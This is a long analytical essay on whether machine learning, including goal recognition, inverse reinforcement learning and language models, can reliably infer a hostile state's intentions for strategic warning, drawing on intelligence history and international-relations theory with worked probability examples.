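# Can Machine Learning Models Reliably Infer an Adversary's Intentions?

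## What it means to infer an adversary's intention

Intelligence services try to predict what other states and armed groups will do. Warning intelligence is the branch of this work that looks for signs that a hostile power may be about to attack. A warning is called strategic if it reaches national leaders early enough for them to act. The branch took its modern form early in the Cold War, when American officials who remembered Pearl Harbor feared another surprise attack. For decades its analysts worked by hand, with lists of signs to watch for. Computers now do some of this monitoring. Some governments and firms go further and say that machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, can be used to infer an adversary's intentions from these signs. Whether it can depends a good deal on what counts as an intention.

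### Capability, intention, decision and action

A capability is what an actor can do, and an intention is what the actor has decided, or is disposed, to do. A decision is the moment when a leader or a leadership commits to a course, and an action is what then happens, which others can see. One often occurs without another. A state may be able to invade its neighbour for fifty years and never intend to. A ruler may be disposed to invade if a chance turns up, without having decided anything. Another may decide to invade and issue the orders, then call off the invasion. A border clash may grow into a war that neither side intended.

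The definition of intention covers both decisions and dispositions. A decision tends to leave traces, because somebody has to write orders and move fuel, but a disposition may leave none, which makes it harder to detect. Either can change, so a reading that is correct in March may be wrong by June. Scholars have often used the word "intention" loosely. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of the English and Chinese literature, argues that a theory of intentions needs a definition separate from motives, preferences, goals and grand strategy. For example, an analyst may know that a government would like to hold an island without knowing whether it plans to take the island by force.

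An adversary's capabilities are easier to learn than its intentions, because satellites can photograph weapons such as tanks. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), which began in the early 1970s as a classified textbook, draws on Grabo's work over about twenty-five years as an American warning analyst. In the preface, her editor, Jan Goldman, writes that numbers of Warsaw Pact tanks, aircraft and ships were hard to find, but still easier to get than insight into the intentions of communist leaders.

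Questions about intention also differ in scale. Whether an approaching aircraft is attacking is a tactical question. The radar operator knows its speed, height and heading, perhaps has thousands of earlier flights for comparison, and learns the right answer within minutes. The pilot already has orders, so the task is to recognise an action in progress. Whether a state will go to war next year is a strategic question. The decision lies with a handful of people who may not have made it yet, and there are few comparable past cases. Good results on tactical questions are therefore only weak evidence that a model can answer strategic ones, though advocates sometimes treat the two as the same. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) cites Raven Sentry, a US military tool for predicting Taliban attacks, beside the firm Rhombus Power's reported prediction of Russia's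 invasion of Ukraine, as if both were evidence for the same ability.

### From observation to decision

A satellite image showing forty railway wagons at a depot that usually holds ten is an observation. It becomes an indicator if analysts have reason to think such an event is more likely when the adversary is preparing a given action. *Combating Surprise*, a CIA article, proposes finding indicators by working backwards from a feared event and listing the steps or conditions that would lead up to it. Leaders' statements can also be indicators, and a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks argues that American intelligence should give them more prominence. But statements are easy to fake, so theorists put more trust in costly signals, which are acts too burdensome for an actor with different intentions to imitate.

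An indicator nearly always fits several hypotheses. Extra wagons in a photograph might mean an invasion, an exercise or a bluff to extract concessions. How much they should change the analyst's estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the indicator is under one hypothesis than under another. If the analyst considers only two hypotheses, and the prior (the probability before the new evidence) is 10 per cent for invasion and 90 per cent for an exercise, the odds of invasion are 1 to 9. If the extra wagons are three times as probable before an invasion as before an exercise, the odds become 3 to 9, and the probability of invasion rises to 25 per cent. If they are equally probable in both cases, it stays at 10 per cent, however dramatic the photograph is. Preparations for a big exercise look much like preparations for a war, so the likelihood ratio for many striking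 observations is close to one. An adversary can push it closer still by hiding true preparations (denial) or staging false ones (deception).

Even when an analyst has found a hypothesis probable, Grabo holds that no warning exists until the analyst has conveyed it to the policymaker, who must know that he has been warned. She recalls a meeting at which someone pointed out that analysts using indicators had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. A newcomer replied that "you couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed you." *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, relays a similar account by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, in which intelligence agencies gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan,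 but presidents and defence chiefs, who were pursuing other policies, largely failed to recognise it. People can also make the opposite error, known as automation bias, and accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it.

Software can be used at any step on this path, and a claim about one step does not carry over to the next. A program that counts wagons saves labour but makes no judgement about anybody's plans. Similarly, Balakrishnan and colleagues observe that many commercial platforms that merge news text, social media and satellite images show the user what is happening now and predict little.

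### Three kinds of system

The most familiar kind of model learns from past events. Its builders assemble a table in which each row might be one country in one month, with columns for things like economic growth, recent violence and troop sightings, and a last column recording whether a war, coup or attack followed. The program finds the weights that best reproduce the last column and applies them to rows whose outcome nobody knows yet. The result is a risk score or a probability for a place and a period. Balakrishnan and colleagues sort such models by their output and how far ahead they forecast. Scores for political instability cover years, and some vendors claim to predict conflict risk two years out. Forecasts of how an expected event, such as an election, will turn out cover weeks or months. Forecasts of where troops or violence will appear cover days to weeks and small areas of special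 interest, such as the Taiwan Strait. Their report objects that most policymakers would say they did not need a long-range score to learn that Niger will be less stable than Denmark.

In all of these, the model predicts an event. The table has no column for intentions, and if the briefing mentions an intention, a human reader added it.

Such systems also need many examples, and the events that matter most are rare. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues 'Abductive' Reasoning to Divine Intent* quotes Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, as saying that the rarity of terrorism is good news but makes the problem much harder for AI. The article reports that American research agencies responded in the late 2010s by funding programs that reason from an observed effect back to its most likely cause. One project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought to generate several explicit interpretations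 of the same events from noisy and possibly deceptive sources. Rick Pavlik of the contractor Polaris Alpha gave the example of inferring an adversary's intention, the cause, from unusual troop movements, the effect. He also acknowledged that general tools for the job did not yet exist.

Goal recognition formalizes that backward reasoning. The builder lists the goals an agent might have, the actions open to it and the cost of each action. The program then computes how well a series of observed actions fits an efficient route to each goal, combines that fit with a prior, and returns a probability for every goal on the list. When a column of lorries drives past the turning to the training ground, "exercise" becomes less probable, because a commander who wanted an exercise would have turned there. The output is a statement about intention, but its accuracy depends on the list and the costs. If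 the true goal is missing, the program will spread its probability over the wrong ones. If the builder bases the costs on their own values, they commit mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons as one would oneself, and the calculation will not correct the error.

The third kind is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text, answers questions and can act as an agent. Its input is reporting, such as cables, news stories and transcripts of speeches, together with a question in ordinary words. Its output is also text, such as a summary, a set of rival explanations, a probability or a recommendation. Because nobody has to define columns or list goals beforehand, it is hard to locate the assumptions about the adversary. Balakrishnan and colleagues expect these models to help analysts develop scenarios and test hypotheses, partly because they consider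 them less susceptible to human cognitive biases. The one study they cite there is about hallucinations, the false statements that such models produce with apparent confidence, and not about bias.

### What advocates and sceptics claim

A strong recent version of the optimistic case combines the second and third kinds. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *NEURINT in the Age of Generative Agentic AI*, an essay from the US National Defense University, propose a team of AI agents to study a foreign leadership. One agent would analyse political discourse and another would model the psychology of leaders, while a supervising layer merged the results with intelligence reporting. The team would build "cognitive digital twins", probabilistic models of a person or an organisation that update as information arrives and forecast its likely responses under different conditions. The twins would help to identify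 escalation thresholds and give governments a chance to act before any hostile move. Giordano and Annett seek better anticipation, not perfect prediction, and want human review and competing models throughout. They recommend building validated twins but report no trial of one against the later conduct of a real leader.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes technological secrets from "social secrets", such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. It suggests that in an extreme limit AI may approximate closed-door deliberations that nobody ever spied on or leaked. It bases this on research in which statistical methods and AI drew strong inferences about human behaviour. Yet it also lists as unresolved how well AI will produce insight under deception and how capable it will be at forecasting behaviour. It adds that AI can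 now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. That is an important achievement, but it differs from inferring intentions, because a good forecaster can put sensible odds on an invasion from the record of similar disputes without any view of what the ruler has decided.

The 2025 study by Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, produced jointly by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, takes a middle position. It found no AI system that can reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, but judged radical improvement possible. It named two promising uses that don't require predicting when a conflict will start: tracking risk indicators more accurately, and working out the possible consequences of a shock just after it happens. Prediction is harder because wars are rare and the data on them patchy,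 and because individual leaders' decisions may be impulsive, opportunistic or deliberately concealed, and hard to deduce even from good classified intelligence.

The study surveys informed opinion through a review of three years of literature and interviews with officials, academics and firms in Britain and the United States. It ran no trial of its own. Opinion was divided, and some interviewees doubted that AI would ever predict conflict years in advance. Language models have improved greatly since the study appeared in April 2025. The study allowed for this, and said that the arrival of general AI could change the outlook. Still, it mostly recommends better data, beginning with common standards for collecting it, followed by a suite of models whose outputs analysts would compare, and finally a simulation that would run thousands of possible paths to conflict. Two months later, in the Townhall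 column *The Intelligence Community's Strategic Imperative* (2025), SCSP called for large and sustained investment in such a platform and conceded that it "is still theoretical".

Among the sceptics, Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, accepts that AI may massively improve the amount and quality of intelligence but argues that some of it, including foreign leaders' intentions, can still be obtained only from human sources. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, makes a broader argument. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026), published in *International Security*, concludes that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but will not eliminate strategic surprise. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) later sets out the steps of the argument for a general audience.

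Data on an adversary's intentions are limited because some targets, such as North Korea, remain hard to observe and classification rules prevent information from being combined. Adversaries also plant falsehoods, which AI makes easier to produce. The data that are available describe the past. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States stopped its U-2 flights over the island for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there because it had never done anything similar. Brenner argues that a system with only historical data will tend to make the same mistake. He also cites the strategist Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and the less risky it becomes. Some leaders are also closed to any warning. Even with perfect data and open-minded leaders, the future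 would not be fixed, since the same situation can develop in more than one way and governments react to one another's moves.

This view belongs to an older line of thought. An article in the Australian defence publication The Forge describes an "orthodox" school, including Richard Betts, James Wirtz and Handel, that sees surprise as inherent in international politics. Scholars also dispute whether great powers can read one another's intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016), in *Correspondence*, responded to Sebastian Rosato's contention that such intentions are inscrutable. Brenner makes a good case that surprise will not disappear, but the more careful advocates do not promise that it will. The case also leaves open how much better than a human analyst a machine might be. A closed mind is also a fault in the person who receives the warning, who could reject a correct inference as easily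 as a wrong one.

### What "reliable" would require

Two of the usual measures of a warning system are precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real events for which it raised an alarm. If a system raises twenty alarms in a decade, five of them before real attacks, and ten attacks occur in all, its precision is 25 per cent and its recall 50 per cent. Lowering the threshold for an alarm usually raises recall but reduces precision. Precision falls more when the base rate, the frequency of attacks among all cases, is low.

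A system that states probabilities also needs to be calibrated, so that about 30 per cent of the events to which it gives a 30 per cent chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. If a program gives a war a 70 per cent chance and the war breaks out, that one case is almost no evidence of calibration. Lead time matters too, because users need different amounts of it. An hour's notice may save an air-defence crew but be useless to a diplomat trying to prevent the war. Brenner counts a gain of hours or days as valuable. Vendors seldom report all these figures in a comparable way, and Balakrishnan and colleagues name inconsistent performance metrics as one reason why systems are hard to compare. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against sorting warnings simply into successes and failures and offers a finer typology.

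These figures mean little unless they hold up against an opponent who knows he is being watched. Brenner notes that carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain, but governments adjust to each other. Once an army learns that a rival's software counts wagons, it can send the wagons at night or send empty ones every month. The software then faces distribution shift, a difference between the cases it learned from and the cases it is used on, which here the adversary has caused on purpose. Mulligan imagines a state that generates ten fake telephone calls for every real one of intelligence value. An interception program that scored very well before the change might then do its owners more harm than good.

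### The missing answer key

All of these measures require knowing the right answer. Someone soon learns it for the aircraft on the radar screen, but the best evidence of a state's intention is in archives, memoirs and the minds of a few people, and may never become public. Researchers therefore use a proxy, usually whether an attack happened.

Using outcomes as a stand-in for intentions can make a correct inference look wrong and a wrong one look correct. If a system detects a ruler's decision to invade, and the ruler gives up after the intended victim mobilises, the data will show a false alarm even though the system was right about the intention. The data will show a success if the system mistakes a bluff for a decision to invade and the bluff then escalates into a war nobody had chosen. When the ruler has not made up his mind, there is no decision to detect. An intermediate probability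 may then be the best possible answer, but the data will record only whether an invasion happened.

This problem affects training as well as testing. A model that learns from past attacks is trained on the preparations that ended in war. Plans that leaders cancelled, or that a timely warning deterred, are recorded as peace, so the model learns that real preparations for war were harmless. More data of the same kind would not fix this. Balakrishnan and colleagues would like records on tens of thousands of conflicts and episodes of instability, where most collections now hold dozens or hundreds of samples. They also want data on the beliefs, biases and reasoning of decision-makers, but to code it someone would have to judge what those leaders believed, which is the judgement the model was supposed to make. In a laboratory game, the experimenter can assign each player a goal and check every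 guess against it, but the players are not heads of government and do not risk losing a war.

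## What theory says can be learned from behaviour

Theorists can get around the lack of verified intentions by assuming that an agent has a particular goal and asking how much its behaviour would reveal. Computer scientists have done this with exact models of small environments. Political scientists have asked the same question about states, whose options and costs nobody can fully specify.

### Goal recognition, step by step

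Many systems build on a method from Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. They describe the task as planning in reverse. A planner is a program that starts from a goal and searches for a cheap sequence of actions that reaches it. A recogniser starts from some of the actions and searches for the goal. From the builder's list of goals, priors and action costs, the program gives each goal G a probability after some actions O by Bayes' rule:

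P(G | O) = α × P(O | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the prior, P(O | G) is the probability of those actions if the agent is pursuing G, and α is a constant that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

The hard part is P(O | G), because there is seldom a record of how agents with each goal behave. Ramírez and Geffner derive it from costs. For each goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. The first cost minus the second, Δ, shows how far out of its way the agent has gone if G really is its goal. The likelihood is then

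P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

where a higher β means an agent that keeps more strictly to cheap plans. If the two plans cost the same, Δ is zero and the likelihood is one half. If the observed actions are a long detour on the way to G, the likelihood falls towards zero. If no plan for G can avoid them, it is one.

Their example is a walker who starts at the bottom of an 11 by 11 grid and may be heading for any of six destinations, A to F. A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step about 1.4. After six steps, the shortest route to A that includes the walker's path has length about 11.2, and the shortest that avoids it about 8.1, so Δ is about 3.2. For C, Δ is only about 0.8. With equal priors and β set to 1, C is about seven and a half times as probable as A. The walker is actually taking a roundabout path to E. The most probable destinations are A, B and C at the start, C and D after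 step seven, and E alone only after step eleven. The final answer is correct, but it would have left little time to warn E.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of puzzles. In one, the program had to guess which of twenty words someone was spelling with blocks, and in another, what an intruder in a computer network was after. When the program was given half of the agent's actions and computed the costs exactly, the true goal was always among those it ranked highest. When it was given only a tenth, the true goal was still among the highest-ranked in at least three-quarters of the problems in every set, but in the word puzzle an average of six words tied for first place. The hidden plans came mostly from planners or existing libraries of plans, so the tests show that the method works when agents are about as rational as the formula assumes and have no reason to mislead anyone.

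### A mobilisation that fits two plans

A warning analyst would probably take the likelihoods from past frequencies rather than from costs, but Bayes' rule is the same. Suppose 5 per cent of a neighbouring army's large, unusual movements are preparations for an attack and the rest are exercises. The neighbour calls up its reservists in 90 per cent of attack preparations and 30 per cent of exercises, so the likelihood ratio of a call-up is 3.

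Out of 1,000 such episodes, 50 are attack preparations, and 45 of those include a mobilisation. The other 950 are exercises, and 285 of those include one. When an analyst sees a mobilisation, the probability of attack is therefore 45 in 330, or about 14 per cent. This would be the precision of mobilisation as an alarm, and its recall would be 90 per cent.

Then the neighbour learns what its rival is watching and starts to call up reservists in 90 per cent of its exercises too. Mobilisation now accompanies 855 exercises and 45 attacks, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing a mobilisation leaves the probability of attack at 5 per cent, even though the satellites work as well as before. If the neighbour also hides two-thirds of the call-ups that precede real attacks, the analyst will see 15 of those against 855 in exercises, and a visible mobilisation will lower the probability of attack to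 under 2 per cent. Egypt's repeated exercises before the war of October 1973 had a somewhat similar effect.

The cost formula gives the same result. If an exercise and an attack begin with the same moves, and those moves are equally efficient for both purposes, the two goals receive the same likelihood, so observing the moves does not change their relative probability. Better planning software would not help distinguish them.

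### Assumptions about the agent

In the example, the analyst knew that there were only two possibilities. Goal recognition generally depends on such a list. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) defines the problem so that the true goal is always among the candidates. Its method uses landmarks, which are steps that every plan for a goal must include. An invasion across a strait, for instance, requires loading ships, so empty harbours are good evidence against one if the observer can see all the harbours. Full harbours are weaker evidence of an invasion, because a landing exercise needs ships as well. The method therefore gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share. But the landmarks are derived from a model of the world, and an attacker who finds a route that the modeller did not think of may complete none of the expected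 steps.

In *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022) are unusually frank about the assumptions behind their method for stopping an opponent. In their example, police are chasing a terrorist who may leave the city by bus, train or plane. The police know her options and abilities, her real goal is always among those they consider, she follows an efficient plan, she never changes her goal or plan, and each side sees everything the other does. Pozanco and colleagues consider most of these assumptions common in research or in practice, and say that in police work and cyber security the defender usually knows the enemy's model and the goals that matter. It is plausible that police would know this about a fugitive with three ways out of a city, but much less plausible that a defender would know it about a foreign cabinet.

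Ramírez and Geffner's formula may become overconfident if the agent is less rational than it assumes. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, had a simulated walker set off efficiently towards one of three destinations and then go round in loops, which is wasteful whatever the destination. The loops should make an observer less confident, but with β at 1, the formula raised the probability of the leading destination from 97 to 98 per cent after one loop. With β at 0.1, the probability rose from 42 to 48 per cent over ten visits to the same square. The loops add the same amount to Δ for every goal, so every likelihood falls, but the smaller ones fall proportionally more and the leader's share grows. Masters and Sardina propose a corrected formula that keeps the ranking but moves the probabilities closer together as the agent's behaviour becomes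 stranger. When confidence drops below a set level, the program can flag possible deception. This helps against an opponent whose deception looks erratic, but not against an army that runs a plausible exercise.

Other researchers have loosened the rationality assumption without giving it up. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models agents with limited ability to plan ahead. It also reports that an adapted version of the older cost-based method remained accurate on many roundabout paths, though it could take thirty times as long to compute. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) still describes the cost-based approach as grounded in the agent's rationality.

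The remaining assumption matters most for intelligence work. Researchers call recognition "keyhole" when the agent does not know or care that someone is watching, "intended" when the agent cooperates, and "obstructed" or "deceptive" when the agent works against the observer. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) reviewed the literature, identified twenty distinct assumptions and worked out which ones apply when a paper does not mention them. By default, recognition is keyhole, and the agent has one goal that never changes and shares the observer's model of the world and its costs. The program can then infer the agent's goal by working out which goal would lead the observer to take the same actions. Intelligence analysts would call this mirror-imaging. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) relaxed the requirement for a complete and accurate model, with good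 results in tests, but covered only keyhole recognition.

Military researchers have long known not to assume that an adversary acts openly. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) treats detecting deception alongside recognising intent, because a capable adversary will probably conceal his plans. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) modelled an observer with limited attention and memory and showed that false beliefs can arise and persist even when the observer can see the whole environment.

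### Why conduct underdetermines aims

Unlike goal recognition, which chooses from a list of possible goals, inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent values without such a list. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method starts from the behaviour, called a policy, and works back to a reward function that would explain it. If this worked on governments, an analyst could learn what a government values and then calculate what it would do in a future crisis.

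Researchers have known since the field began that behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. A reward function that gives the same number to everything makes all conduct equally good, so it is consistent with any conduct. Multiplying every reward by ten also leaves the agent's optimal behaviour unchanged. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) treats this ambiguity as superficial and separates it from ambiguity that arises because the observer has seen the agent in too few situations. Suppose a state keeps three divisions on its border for twenty years. It may fear an attack, or it may be waiting for its neighbour to weaken. While the neighbour is strong, both aims produce the same deployment, so another twenty years of observation would not distinguish them. Observing the state while its neighbour was weak might reveal which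 aim it has. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose the environments needs only a small number of them to remove this second kind of ambiguity, if the agent always acts optimally.

Intelligence services cannot set up such experiments. They have to wait for circumstances to change, and the leader often changes too. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions several kinds of data cannot distinguish, and found that there are often many, even with unlimited data. How much this matters depends on how the inferred reward function is used. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), many researchers could safely ignore the problem because every reward function that fitted their data served their purpose equally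 well, but others ran into trouble when they used an inferred reward function in a new environment. Strategic warning nearly always involves a new environment, since analysts must predict what a government will do in circumstances that have not arisen before.

All this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns wants into actions, and without that knowledge the ambiguity is much worse. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a reward function and a "planner", which covers everything that connects wants with behaviour, including biases and mistakes. Even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour, given a suitable planner. A ruler who masses troops and never attacks may want peace and pursue it competently, or he may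 equally want war and always do the opposite of what would achieve it.

Preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the second story, even though it seems absurd. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of each pair of wants and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few symbols, so the peaceful ruler and the incompetent warmonger are about equally simple. They prove that some degenerate accounts, such as one in which the ruler wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, are close to the minimum length. They conjecture that any psychologically realistic account must be longer, arguing that a description of human bias would need many separate facts.

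Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, or beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must share such assumptions. But Mindermann and Armstrong also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An analyst who judges a foreign leader has the assumptions of his own society, and a program trained on text or on analysts' judgements will absorb the assumptions of the people who wrote them.

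The theorem does not prove that warning is impossible. The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that if two theories make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and an observer can use either one equally well for prediction. An analyst who knew what a ruler would do in every situation would therefore not need to know what the ruler wanted. But real analysts know only what he did in a few situations, and how they extend that record to a new one depends on the motive and degree of competence they attribute to him.

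Small errors in those attributions may or may not be serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far an agent's behaviour can depart from the standard models before inferences about its aims go wrong. The standard models assume that the agent chooses optimally or with random errors, discounts the future at a constant rate and is neutral towards risk. People do none of these consistently, and Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to remove every departure from the models, except perhaps in very narrow domains. One experimental study they review confirmed that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Another showed that mistakes about which options the agent had can be catastrophic. An observer could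 easily make this mistake about a foreign leader who rejected a compromise because his generals would have overthrown him, not because he wanted a war.

Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to real opponents. From the logs of computers that hackers had broken into, they inferred how much each attacker cared about goals such as avoiding detection, staying in the system for a long time and causing damage. They acknowledge that attackers' true preferences are usually unavailable, so they checked whether the results of two different inference techniques agreed. Agreement shows that the result does not depend on which technique was used, but it cannot show that the result is true, because both techniques used the same model of the attacker, with the same eight possible actions and six preferences.

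### What a bluffer cannot afford

Political scientists have asked which kinds of conduct an adversary cannot easily fake. Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), separated signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on an understanding between the parties, such as a diplomatic note or the recall of an ambassador. A liar can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is conduct that observers treat as evidence in itself, because they think it is closely tied to what the actor can or will do. For example, a remark that leaders make when they think nobody else is listening is more convincing than the same remark in a speech. Jervis also pointed out that an actor who discovers which indices his opponent trusts can start to manipulate them, as the neighbour in the example above could once it learned that mobilisation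 was an index.

James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why governments have reason to lie about the things others need to know. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the first would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and a war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second, so both would prefer any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70. One reason Fearon gives for rational governments failing to find such a division is that each has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and an incentive to exaggerate both to get a larger share. Another is that neither side may be able to trust the other to keep a bargain later, especially when the balance of power is shifting, so war can break out even between governments that fully understand each other's aims.

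Costly signals are a partial remedy. If a leader who is bluffing values an island at 20 and a leader who would really fight for it values it at 60, an act that costs 30 is worthwhile only for the second, even if it wins the island outright. An observer who sees the act can rule out the bluffer, so the likelihood ratio is very large. If the act cost only 10, both leaders would perform it and it would reveal nothing. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs, for example by moving an army, which uses up money whatever happens next. Or he can tie his hands by making a public commitment, which damages him politically only if he backs down.

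This improves on the simple count of indicators because it explains why some likelihood ratios should stay high even when the adversary knows what his opponent is looking for. But the observer has to know roughly how much a bluffer would be willing to pay, which is itself private information. Thirty may be prohibitive for one regime and trivial for another that does not answer to taxpayers. The theory also fits leaders who want others to believe them, such as one who threatens war to win a concession. A leader planning a surprise attack wants to hide his plan and will avoid any act that would reveal it. The informative signals then come from peaceful governments, which can do things that a government planning an attack would not be willing to do. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains the end of the Cold War in this way. Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions,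 including a promise in December 1988 to cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men, persuaded Western governments because a leadership that still meant to expand would not have made them.

### Whether great powers' intentions are inscrutable

Sebastian Rosato doubts that even such gestures reveal much about intentions. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (*International Security*, winter 2014–15) reviews evidence that other scholars considered informative, including a state's ideology, form of government, arms-control agreements and membership of international institutions. Rosato argues that neither a great power's domestic character nor its behaviour allows others to be confident about its present intentions, and that its future intentions are even harder to judge. A state with aggressive plans may sign an arms treaty because it is not yet ready to act on them, or join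 an institution because membership is useful. In terms of the mobilisation example, Rosato is claiming that nearly all the likelihood ratios are too close to one to produce confidence.

The 2016 replies by Charles Glaser, Kydd and others belong to a school that treats knowledge of a rival's motives as a matter of degree. In Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), the variables that should determine a state's strategy include military power and the state's information about its rival's motives. On this view, a government can act sensibly on an estimate that is far from certain. If precautions would prevent the harm of a surprise attack and cost a tenth as much as that harm, they are worth taking once the probability of attack exceeds 10 per cent. A mobilisation that raised the probability from 5 to 14 per cent would then justify a change of policy, even though an attack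 remained unlikely.

I think both sides can be right about this, since Rosato's subject is confidence and Glaser's is choice.

Rosato's argument applies much more strongly to a system meant to identify a government's intentions than to one that only helps decide when precautions are worth taking.

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines how governments judge intentions in practice. It draws on some 30,000 archival documents about three cases: British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American judgements of the Soviet Union under President Carter and again at the end of the Cold War. Political leaders often overlooked costly signals and relied on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, which they interpreted in light of what they already expected. Intelligence organisations concentrated on the adversary's military inventory,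 which they had the staff and expertise to measure. Three cases cannot establish how common these habits are, and the study explains how people reached their judgements more than how often they were right. Still, it suggests that a program could weigh costly signals consistently, without being swayed by personal impressions. But if an intelligence service gave the program mainly counts of ships and tanks, the program would faster reproduce the service's focus on military inventory.

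### Intentions not yet formed, and intentions that change

A government may not have decided whether to attack, in which case its signals cannot reveal a decision. Its intentions are then conditional. For example, it would attack if its neighbour's ally withdrew or the price of oil collapsed. An observer can try to learn these conditions, but the leaders themselves may not know how they would react. Their choice may also depend on what the observer's own government does. In Fearon's bargaining example, whether the first state fights depends on what the second one offers, so studying the first state alone could not show whether it would fight.

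Some opponents are unpredictable on purpose. A poker player who bluffs only with certain hands soon becomes predictable, so a good player bluffs at random in the right proportion. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of how programs model one another, note that a method which expects the same action every time in the same situation cannot account for deliberate randomness or mistakes. Against a player who randomises well, the best possible forecast is the probability of each action.

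An adversary's intentions can also change. Hitler decided in the autumn of 1939 to attack in the west and kept to that decision, but he postponed the attack more than two dozen times before May 1940. An officer in German military intelligence gave the Dutch accurate reports of several of the planned dates, but each postponement made the next report harder to believe.

Knowledge of an adversary's intentions can go out of date quickly. If an analyst learns with certainty in January that a leadership does not intend to attack, and the chance that it changes its mind is 2 per cent in any month, the chance that it has done so at least once by the following January is about 22 per cent. To keep the estimate current, the analyst needs fresh evidence and an estimate of the monthly rate of change, which has to come from a small number of past reversals, many of them secret. Goal-recognition research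 offers little help with this problem. Masters and Vered report that one group explored changing goals as early as 2005, but that this work does not appear to have caught on. Albrecht and Stone found that more methods now allow for agents that adapt, but still listed changing behaviour among the open problems.

### Which limits more data removes

More data of the same kind helps when the problem is noise or gaps in the record. If a cloud hides one depot, another satellite pass may show it. Independent indicators can also raise a low probability quickly. From a starting probability of 5 per cent, one indicator with a likelihood ratio of 3 gives about 14 per cent, two give 32 per cent, three give 59 per cent and five give 93 per cent. But independence is a demanding assumption. The call-up of reservists, the cancellation of leave and the movement of fuel may all follow from a single order,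 which the general staff would also issue for a big exercise. Once the analyst has seen the first indicator, the others may add almost nothing, and a program that still multiplies the ratios will give 59 per cent when the evidence supports about 14. Data on more past mobilisations would help to measure this overlap.

As the border example showed, observing a rival in different circumstances can reveal intentions that repeated observation in the same circumstances cannot. Governments sometimes create such circumstances deliberately. If a state offers its rival a fair compromise and the rival refuses, the state learns something that years of watching would not have revealed, provided that little else could explain the refusal. The test can be dangerous if the rival takes the offer as a sign of weakness.

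If an adversary has made two plans look alike, more evidence of the same kind does not help to tell them apart. A thousand indicators with a likelihood ratio of one leave the probability at 5 per cent. The observer needs evidence that the adversary cannot control or would lose too much by faking, and must expect that evidence to lose its value once the adversary learns of it. No amount of observed behaviour can replace the assumptions about motive and competence that Mindermann and Armstrong showed to be necessary. Those assumptions can come from history, knowledge of the country or people who have dealt with its leaders, and they can be wrong.

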